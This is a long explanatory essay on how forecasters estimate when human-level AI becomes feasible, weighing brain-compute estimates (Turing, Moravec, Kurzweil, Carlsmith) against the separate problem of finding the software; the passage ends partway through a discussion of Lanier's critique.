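# Hardware and software in estimates of when human-level AI becomes feasible

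## What a forecast has to estimate

Human-level artificial intelligence means a computer system that does people's intellectual work about as well as they do. Forecasters have tried to date its arrival since the first electronic computers, and many of them start from the brain. They estimate how much computing the brain does and how fast computers are improving, then calculate the year in which computers will match the brain. Much of the method's appeal is that both estimates are numbers. But a computer as powerful as a brain can do nothing without a program, and forecasters cannot learn from a count of brain cells what that program is, how long it is, or when anyone will have it.

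Forecasters differ on how much "human-level" has to cover. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine does well if a questioner often cannot tell it from a person in typed conversation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) included every cognitive task the brain can perform, such as, within a week, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* or, within an hour, reading the description of a complex software problem and writing the code for it. Forecasters who start from the brain usually mean something like this broader sense, since they set out to match the whole brain. A machine could pass Turing's test years before it met the broader standard, so two forecasters who agree about everything else can name different years.

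### Five quantities

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, the cells that signal to one another with electrical pulses, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions at which a pulse in one neuron affects the next (Carlsmith 2020, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*). *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely 2024) traces the familiar count of 86 billion neurons to a study of four brains and, with a second study of five brains, puts the range that the data support at 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for forecasting, because the synapse count alone is uncertain by a factor of ten and the estimates based on it vary much more.

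"Matching the brain" can refer to any of five things: the computing needed to run a mind, the memory it occupies, the length of the program it starts with, the content it learns, and the effort needed to find the starting program.

**Running compute** is the speed a computer needs to run a finished system as fast as a person thinks. It is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations the computer does per second. Each operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The supercomputer El Capitan reaches about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A brain-compute estimate gives the FLOP/s of a computer that could do the brain's tasks, and it depends heavily on how much biology the estimator thinks the computer must reproduce. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, given the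 right software. For copying a brain rather than matching its performance, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 roadmap whose figures range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail.

**Memory** is a separate limit. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, compared pairs of synapses that the same nerve fibre makes on the same branch of a receiving neuron. The two synapses share a history, so a difference in their sizes shows how coarsely the brain sets a synapse's strength. In one region of the rat hippocampus, a structure important for memory, they could distinguish 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse. If every human synapse held as much, a brain could store roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 50 to 600 terabytes. This estimate extrapolates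 a long way from ten pairs of rat synapses, but the cruder assumption of one bit per synapse, which *Artificial Stupidity* adopts, still gives 10¹⁴ bits.

Memory also improves more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory has grown only 1.6-fold in the same interval. Over twenty years at those rates, arithmetic speed would grow about 59,000-fold and the memory rate about 110-fold. A forecaster who looks only at FLOP/s may therefore predict that sufficient hardware will arrive too early.

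**Description length** is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given object or behaviour. Mathematicians also call it Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrey Kolmogorov, and write it

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where U is some fixed computer, p is a program that makes it output x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Take the first million digits of pi. Stored as they stand, at about 3.3 bits per digit, they fill 3.3 million bits. Yet a program of a few hundred characters can calculate and print all of them, so their description length is at most a few thousand bits. A million throws of a fair ten-sided die look much the same on the page, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. A change of programming language shifts K by no more than a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other.

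A short program can still take a lot of time or memory to run. A program that prints a trillion digits of pi is barely longer than one that prints a million, but it takes far more computation. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given output. The length of any program that produces it is an upper bound on K, the length of the shortest one, but there is usually no way to tell how much smaller K might be.

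For a mind, the most important length is that of the starting program, the learning machinery present before any experience. A large brain does not necessarily require a long starting program. As a small illustration, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, modelled 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their method avoids storing the synapses. When a neuron fires, the computer regenerates its connections from a seed for a random-number generator. In a test on under one per cent of the brain's regions, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the baseline. Regeneration works because a map from brain scans, some statistical rules and a seed completely determine the wiring, and because the wiring never changes. A synapse altered by experience would have to be stored.

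**Learned content** is the information a system acquires from experience. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate human information throughput at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about 10⁹. Ten bits per second for eighty years without sleep makes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 3 gigabytes. Scientific American reported the two researchers' own calculation, which found that a lifetime's learning would fit comfortably on a small thumb drive. Three gigabytes is at least ten thousand times less than the synaptic capacity calculated above. Perhaps the brain stores what it learns very redundantly, or perhaps tests of human performance miss most of what people absorb. Counting everything that reaches the senses gives 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bits instead, more than the synapses could hold, so the estimate depends on what counts as learning.

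The **resources needed to find the program** have no agreed unit. When people write software by hand, the unit is years of labour. In machine learning, where a computer adjusts a system's internal numbers until it performs well on examples, the natural measure is training compute, the total number of FLOP used to produce the system (FLOP/s is a rate). Training can take far more compute than using the system. Carlsmith quotes figures for ResNet-152, a network that recognises images: about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and about 10¹⁹ to train the network, a billion times as many. Brain emulation also requires separate estimates for finding the program and running it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate what it would take to run a copy of a brain, but give no general figure for fitting the copy to experimental data, because that varies too much from case to case.

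### The later of two dates

The simplest forecasting rule boils all this down to two dates. Let H be the date on which affordable hardware can run the program, and S the date on which somebody has the program. Human-level AI becomes feasible at

T = max(H, S),

the later of the two. When H comes first, the world has a hardware surplus (many writers call it a hardware overhang): computers already exceed what the undiscovered program will need. When S comes first, engineers have a program that they cannot yet afford to run.

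The CerebroSim work shows that brain-scale hardware is not enough by itself for human-level AI. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, over twenty times the figure Carlsmith thought probably sufficient. Biologists do not know enough about how synapses change to set the rules for a whole brain, so Feng and colleagues gave the simulation fixed synapses, which leave it unable to learn. They designed it to reproduce the resting activity of healthy and epileptic brains, and it performs none of the tasks people use their brains for.

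Human-level AI requires both adequate hardware and adequate software, so the chance of having it by a given year cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate chances. If a forecaster gives the hardware a 90 per cent chance of being ready by then and the software 50 per cent, the combined chance is at most 50 per cent, and it is 45 per cent if the two are independent.

They are probably not independent, and strictly speaking neither is a single date. Hardware can only suffice for some particular program. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge that a builder studies before putting up another: by counting its bricks the builder learns how many are enough, and not how few would do. A more economical program would bring H forward. If H(p) and S(p) are the two dates for a given program p, then

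T = min over p of max(H(p), S(p)),

and a wasteful program that someone finds early competes with an elegant one that turns up later. The research group AI Impacts, whose framework Carlsmith recommends, draws this trade as a set of curves, each joining the combinations of hardware and software that give equal performance.

Hardware can also affect S. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, from about five million games against itself. If human-level software also has to be trained, S depends on when developers can afford the training compute, and the ResNet figures suggest that this could be long after they can afford to run the trained software. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is about how strongly S depends on hardware, and whether human insight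 also has a role.

### Turing's estimate of 1950

Turing's paper is an early example that touches on all five quantities. He estimated the brain's storage capacity at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits and inclined to the lower end. He supposed that the brain used most of this to keep visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the imitation game, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. The Manchester computer of the time held about 165,000 digits, roughly one six-thousandth of 10⁹, but Turing thought 10⁷ was already practicable and expected engineers to supply the rest.

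Turing was not worried about speed, because the parts of a 1950 machine comparable to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he thought left a "margin of safety". This is the weakest step in his estimate, because it compares one component with one neuron and ignores that the brain's neurons all work at once, while a computer of that time carried out its instructions one after another. Later estimates of the brain's computing power multiply the rate of each neuron or synapse by the number of neurons or synapses.

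That left the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if nothing went into the wastepaper basket. The multiplication is

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

which is the 10⁹ of storage over again. In other words, he costed the project as if programmers had to fill the whole store by hand. On that assumption memory, program length and learned content are all the same number, and the cost of finding the program is simply that number divided by a typing rate: some 3,000 person-years, with no allowance for error or for not knowing what to write.

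Turing wanted a quicker method, so he separated three sources of the adult mind that his calculation had combined: its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." If there really was little mechanism, people could program it easily, and teaching the program would take about as much effort as teaching a human child.

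Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can think of a change likely to fix it.

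Turing also saw that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of them, so the machine would need another channel, such as a symbolic language, to learn much in a reasonable time. He was undecided whether the starting program should be as simple as possible or include a complete system of logical inference. He had taught a child machine "a few things", but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

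In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine with 10⁹ digits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. Around 2000, an ordinary desktop computer had about that much working memory, but no program could do what he had forecast. The obvious explanation is that the hardware was sufficient and the software was missing. The evidence also fits the possibility that 10⁹ digits was too little for any program anyone could have found, in which case Turing misjudged the hardware too.

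### Four views

Later forecasters disagree about how these factors relate. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil are the best-known proponents of the view that hardware determines the date, and that the software will follow soon after machines can run it. Critics reply that the bottleneck is understanding how the mind works, which faster computers do not provide by themselves. Others hold that the mind's program is short, because the genome a brain grows from contains far less information than a full description of the brain, so people might find the program sooner than the brain's complexity suggests. Still others hold that developers who use enough computing power for training or search will get programs they could never have written themselves.

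## The view that hardware sets the date

This view holds that the software date, S, follows soon after the hardware date, H, so a forecaster who has dated the hardware has more or less dated human-level AI. Its proponents accept that somebody must write the programs, but they argue that programmers have generally managed to use whatever computing power they could afford, and that AI looked hopeless for decades because researchers had very weak computers. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) described the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power".

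### From the retina to the brain

To put a number on the brain, Moravec looked for a piece of nervous system whose job engineers had already programmed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, settled on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain. In his account each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten of these million-point images a second. That makes 10 million detections a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so

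10⁷ detections/s × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions/s,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, then a common measure of computer speed). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions/s,

or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second allows only 1,000 for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron.

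Moravec checked his estimate against chess. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain at one thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, which would have made the two about equal. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. A third or a hundredth would have been just as plausible, and would have put the brain at 10¹³ or 3 × 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The match therefore supports little more than the rough size of the estimate.

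Moravec's estimate had also risen over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10¹² operations a second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

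### Why software should follow

Moravec cites the history of AI programs as the reason to expect the software to be developed. In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch (as smart bombs did), and 100 MIPS to follow a road, as the self-driving vehicle Navlab did on long trips. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space.

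In reading printed text and recognizing speech, faster computers allowed learning to replace programming that people could no longer do by hand. Programs that read printed text became good at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 million instructions per second (MIPS). Programmers had built the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Programs running at more than 100 MIPS learned unusual typefaces from examples, and the best of them learned everything that way. In 1992 Carnegie Mellon's speech recognizer, Sphinx II, could follow any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words, using a 15-MIPS workstation and another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. It learned its word detectors automatically from hundreds of hours of recorded speech.

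Ability and computing power both rose over time, but so did other things, including what researchers knew. Moravec's better evidence comes from a period when AI researchers' computing power did not increase. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS because their budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. Moravec traces the decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. He judges that AI made little progress in those thirty years, even though researchers had that time to develop their ideas. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, and machines soon read text, recognised speech and drove across the country.

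Computer chess offers a comparison, because computer companies kept lending chess programmers their best machines. Chess programs improved steadily through the same decades, from beginner level in 1956 to world champion in 1997. Moravec credits "a handful of good ideas", better tuning, larger stores of known openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. This is good evidence that a shortage of computing power can hold a field back, but weaker evidence that computing power alone will move a field forward. Unlike most other intellectual work, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can improve simply by using extra speed to look further ahead.

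### Two timetables

Moravec thought that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1997 an ordinary personal computer provided a little over 100 MIPS, which was a million times too little, so computing power per dollar had to double twenty times. It had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, the $1,000 machine would arrive in 2037, 2027 or 2017, respectively. Moravec forecast that it would arrive in the 2020s, and expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

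Kurzweil allowed a longer gap between hardware and software. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published on Edge, he expected that hardware capable of emulating the brain would cost $1,000 by 2020, and that the software would take until around 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power was higher than Moravec's. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second each to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and later used 10¹⁶.

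Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. Scientists would scan it, work out the methods of its several hundred regions, and write programs that did the same job as whole clusters of neurons, often with much less computation. He thought this work was well under way, and that the small size of the genome showed the brain's initial design was manageable. He got the hardware date by extrapolating a measured trend, but his ten-year gap is a judgement about the pace of brain science.

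### Carlsmith's four methods

For his 2020 study, Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and estimated the brain's computing in four ways. He put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations needed to imitate the signals between cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and its neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses arrive at synapses each second. In the simplest model, each pulse requires one addition, of the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations per pulse in case this model misses something, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes about as much computing again, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and he thought learning plausibly fits in the same range.

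Moravec's functional method takes the computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates motion, adapts to the light, and can signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling from the retina to the brain is also uncertain, because the brain is a thousand to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure for the retina therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, and the neural networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gave the higher range little weight, since those networks may well use far more computation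 than the task requires. A similar calculation from image-recognition networks and the visual cortex gave him 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, with inputs he called "very made-up".

Carlsmith's limit method uses physics to estimate an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer doing such arithmetic on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The brain could in theory exceed this limit, because a system can compute while erasing very few bits, but several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP/s.

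The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts used it to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, while the computer scientist Paul Christiano's looser comparison with a single graphics processor suggests 10¹⁴ or less. Carlsmith had not checked either figure.

Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is in the middle of the mechanistic range. He put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent, so the amount he was fairly confident would be enough is still a million times his best guess.

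Much of this spread comes from the estimators' choices. Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith preferred a much lower rate because firing uses energy, and by one calculation, neurons averaging 1.8 pulses a second would use more energy than the whole brain does. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates about 10¹⁷ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by assuming that every neuron fires at its physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. At one pulse a second, the same formula gives about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a pulse has arrived, needs at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second.

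Later work has not narrowed the range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and raises it by a factor of 10 to 100 on the grounds that brains are very efficient. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10¹⁵, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, from published estimates that it says range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The first two rely on Carlsmith, so they are not independent evidence for his estimate.

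### How much one neuron computes

All the low estimates treat a neuron as a simple device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Some researchers think this is badly wrong. In a 2015 essay, Dettmers pointed to dendritic spikes, electrical events in the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs, and argued that a single neuron resembles a small neural network. He estimated that the brain performs about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a hundred thousand times Kurzweil's figure, and concluded that superhuman AI was unlikely this century.

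Beniaguev and colleagues made the objection more precise in 2020. They trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), a network with a single hidden layer was enough when the simulation left out NMDA receptors, a type of receptor whose effect depends on the voltage already present. With those receptors included, the team used a network of seven layers. Carlsmith estimates that this network does about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

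Carlsmith took the result seriously but doubted that it showed how much computation a brain needs. The network had to match the cell's voltage and the timing of every pulse, and the brain's work may not depend on such precision. A smaller network might also do as well. Predicting a system can take far more computation than the system usefully performs. For example, it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though nobody can use the hurricane to do a supercomputer's work. He also argued that a branching structure limits how much computation dendrites can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and adding one input takes 1 FLOP while a nonlinear step takes 10. The simple model then takes 1,010 FLOP per update, and a model with ten separately computing branches takes 1,120. This limit is weaker if the branches need updating every millisecond while pulses arrive rarely, and Carlsmith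 still regarded dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in the computation needed to model how neurons fire.

Researchers did find smaller networks. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the accuracy of the original design had almost levelled off at four layers. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated neuron using a model with about twenty internal memories that fade at different rates. Their model had about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 10 million in the earlier network.

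The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in size, and part of the objection remains. The model of Spieler and colleagues needs about 18 million FLOP to process half a second of input, or 3.7 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. For a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, this gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is about 500 times less than the seven-layer network implies but still 4,000 times Carlsmith's best guess. Classic simple neuron models did much worse in the same test, so the extra computation does capture something real about the simulated cell.

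It is less clear whether a machine needs neurons this complex. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) tested networks of these model neurons on spoken digits and on text. Making the neurons more complex improved results, and so did adding more of them, but with a fixed number of parameters, the best networks balanced complexity against number. At least on these tasks, an engineer can therefore make up for simpler neurons by using more of them, and doesn't need to copy the brain's particular balance.

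### What brain-scale hardware costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, that is about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. At that rate, the estimates convert to the following prices.

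| Estimate of the brain's computing | FLOP/s | Cost of chips, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, counting each instruction as one FLOP | 10¹⁴ | $1,100 |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | $11,000 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $110,000 |
| Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | $1.1 million |
| Every neuron modelled as by Spieler and colleagues | 4 × 10¹⁸ | $46 million |
| Every neuron modelled with the seven-layer network | 2 × 10²¹ | $23 billion |

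These are prices for the chips alone, at their theoretical top speed. Servers, electricity and cooling cost extra, and real programs run slower. Performance per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. If that continued through 2026, prices would be about a third lower by the end of the year.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 2020s, and in 2025 that much computing cost $1,100. That price is for a fraction of a data-centre chip, which nobody can buy separately, but the figures for consumer graphics cards are much the same. Ponce's chart of Epoch AI's data shows that the best card of 2022 delivered over 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar, or 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000. That figure is for 32-bit arithmetic, and AI training usually runs faster at lower precision, as Our World in Data notes in *GPU computational performance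 per dollar* (2025).

Memory has not kept up with processing speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and thought that a well-balanced computer should have about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The graphics processors that Spieler and colleagues used hold at most 80 gigabytes each, so it would take 1,250 of them to hold 100 terabytes in fast memory. A human-level program may need much less, particularly if people learn only the few gigabytes that Zheng and Meister's figures suggest. Even so, the $1,100 covers only the arithmetic, not the whole machine Moravec described.

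Kurzweil's date was too early. According to Carlsmith, a graphics processor that did 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $10,000 in 2020. At that rate, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cost about $1 million, a thousand times Kurzweil's price of $1,000. If computing power per dollar keeps growing as it has since 2023, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ FLOP/s around the end of 2037.

The $1,000 target was arguably too strict, however. Grace (2015) calculates that a $1,000 brain that worked forty hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, while a human worker earns several hundred times as much. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) instead estimates when computing as much as a brain does will cost no more than a person. At $100 an hour for three years, the computer could cost $2.6 million. AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing power at 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and gave a 30 per cent chance that hardware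 had already reached this point, 45 per cent that it would do so by 2040, and 25 per cent that it would take longer. At the end of 2025, hardware for the low end of that range cost about $110,000 and hardware for the high end $3.9 million, so by this standard human-level hardware has arrived for all but the highest figures in the range.

### Once the hardware is there

If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right, hardware became cheap enough for human-level AI long before 2025. Grace calculated that hardware matching his estimate cost about $3 an hour to run in 2015 and had been cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009. Human-level AI did not appear in either year. She argued that if the world had certainly passed the threshold without incident, forecasters could rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important. In 2015 nobody could be certain that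 it had, because other estimates of the brain put the cost as high as a trillion dollars an hour. Since then, the price has fallen below a human wage for one estimate after another. Each time this happens and human-level AI does not promptly follow, the strict version of the view, in which the software arrives with the hardware, loses some support.

A defender of this view can answer that researchers need time with the new machines. Kurzweil allowed ten years. Hardware capable of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $100,000 in 2020, which any serious laboratory could afford. Ten years of research would then end in 2030, so events up to 2026 cannot refute this version of the view. But the forecast now depends on the length of the delay, which cannot be determined from brain-compute estimates, since every figure in the table is compatible with a delay of either five or fifty years.

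Cheap hardware does affect how widely the first human-level program could be used. According to Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, enough for roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If each human-level program needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, those chips could run about five million at once. With such a hardware surplus, the first adequate program could go into use on a very large scale within a short time, provided it was about as efficient as the brain and had enough memory. A program that wasted 99 per cent of its computing power would need $1.1 million in chips per copy, and the same chips could run only about fifty thousand copies.

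Having enough hardware does not mean the program is close. Carlsmith warns that a system as capable as the brain could be extremely, even prohibitively, difficult to create on computers that could easily run it. In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on brains and computers, its author accepts that the hardware is sufficient but draws the opposite conclusion from Moravec's. About 1,000 graphics processors could already run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, the comment argues, so the limit must be knowledge of the algorithms. Moravec recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, said much the same in the early 1970s about computers that ran at 1 MIPS.

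## The view that understanding the mind is the bottleneck

McCarthy and those who share his view hold that the software date S depends on how quickly people work out what thinking is, and that faster chips do little to bring S forward. They agree that this understanding is hard to reach, but they give different reasons.

### When the wiring is the simplest description

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that a network of very simple artificial neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. If someone could state exactly what a mind does, some network could therefore do it. In his September 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann discussed this theorem and cautioned that the network might be too large to build and that people might be unable to write the description.

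Von Neumann's example was recognising a triangle. A triangle made of three straight lines that meet at their ends is easy to define. But people also see a triangle when the sides curve, when parts of the sides are missing, or when there is only a patch of shading, and each new case makes the definition longer. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of "visual analogy", the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. Von Neumann could not tell whether a full account of this ability would take thousands of volumes or millions. He thought the connections of the visual brain might themselves be the simplest definition of visual analogy, and that any verbal account might be longer.

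This is a conjecture about description length. A wiring diagram, together with the rules the neurons follow, is one program that produces human vision, so its length is an upper bound on K for vision. If von Neumann was right, K is close to that bound, and the diagram is like the list of die throws that no program can shorten. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann put the visual brain at about a fifth of the whole, or 2 billion switching elements. Suppose each has 1,000 inputs, a low figure for a neuron. Naming one element out of 2 billion takes 31 bits, so the diagram needs

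2 × 10⁹ × 1,000 × 31 ≈ 6 × 10¹³ bits.

Turing's sixty programmers, who could write about 10⁹ digits in fifty years, would need nearly three million years to type it.

Von Neumann had no measurements to support the conjecture, and he relied on a theorem he attributed to the logician Kurt Gödel. Arthur Burks, who edited the Illinois lectures, could not tell which theorem von Neumann meant and wrote to Gödel to ask. Gödel guessed that it was his result that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. He agreed that describing what a mechanism does can require more abstract terms than describing the mechanism. But he added that this implies nothing about the number of symbols, and that the description of what the mechanism does might well be shorter.

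Gödel thought a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other computer, made von Neumann's point better. No procedure can predict everything such a machine will do, so a complete account of its behaviour would have to list infinitely many cases. Yet the machine itself can be very small. This weakens the case for a long program, because it makes the difficulty of defining a triangle poor evidence about the length of a program that recognises one. An adult's visual brain also contains what that person has learned to see. Even if nobody could shorten the adult wiring diagram, a much shorter starting program might have produced it with the help of experience.

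If the conjecture is right and the wiring is its own simplest description, there is no compact theory of vision to discover, and engineers would have to copy the wiring or find some way to grow it. This is a problem for the view that understanding must come first. Von Neumann nevertheless thought that people were unlikely to build automata much more complex than those of 1948, which had at most about a million parts, without "a very advanced and subtle theory". Engineers now make chips with tens of billions of transistors, largely by repeating small circuits that they understand well. It is an open question how far the brain is built in the same way.

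### Many mechanisms instead of one principle

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, attributed intelligence to the mind's "vast diversity" in his book *The Society of Mind* and denied that any single perfect principle lay behind it. He pictured the mind as a large society of simple processes, each different from the others. In 1994 he defended the idea by pointing to the hundreds of regions and cell clusters in the brain, many with their own structure and function.

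On this account no single breakthrough can deliver the program, and S is the date when somebody finds the last mechanism that human-level work requires. Michael Nielsen, who discusses Minsky in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, recalls a public debate about AI in the 1980s at which the mathematician Jack Schwartz said that some of the developments under discussion might lie "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Schwartz was only guessing at the number, but he measured the distance in discoveries, which a chart of computer prices cannot show.

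Nielsen was not persuaded by Minsky. He argued that hundreds of different brain regions might share a few principles, just as one law of gravity explains the very different motions of comets, planets and stars. He cites an experiment from 2000 in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. That area developed a rough version of the map that the visual cortex uses to register the orientation of what the animal sees, and the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. The tests measured only very crude vision. The experiment is decent evidence that two parts of the cortex learn in a similar way, but it provides little evidence about the many structures outside the cortex.

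Minsky's claim mainly affects how many separate things people have to discover. Even with many mechanisms, the program would not be especially long, since 300 mechanisms at 10,000 lines of code each come to 3 million lines, fewer than a modern operating system contains.

### Does software improve as chips do?

In September 2000 Lanier published *One Half a Manifesto*, the essay that Kurzweil answered with his forecast of cheap brain-scale hardware by 2020. Lanier complained that although computers had been doubling in speed about every year and a half, programmers did not seem able to write much better software than before. If anything, he saw a reverse Moore's Law, in which programs became slower and more bloated until they used up the added capacity of new machines.

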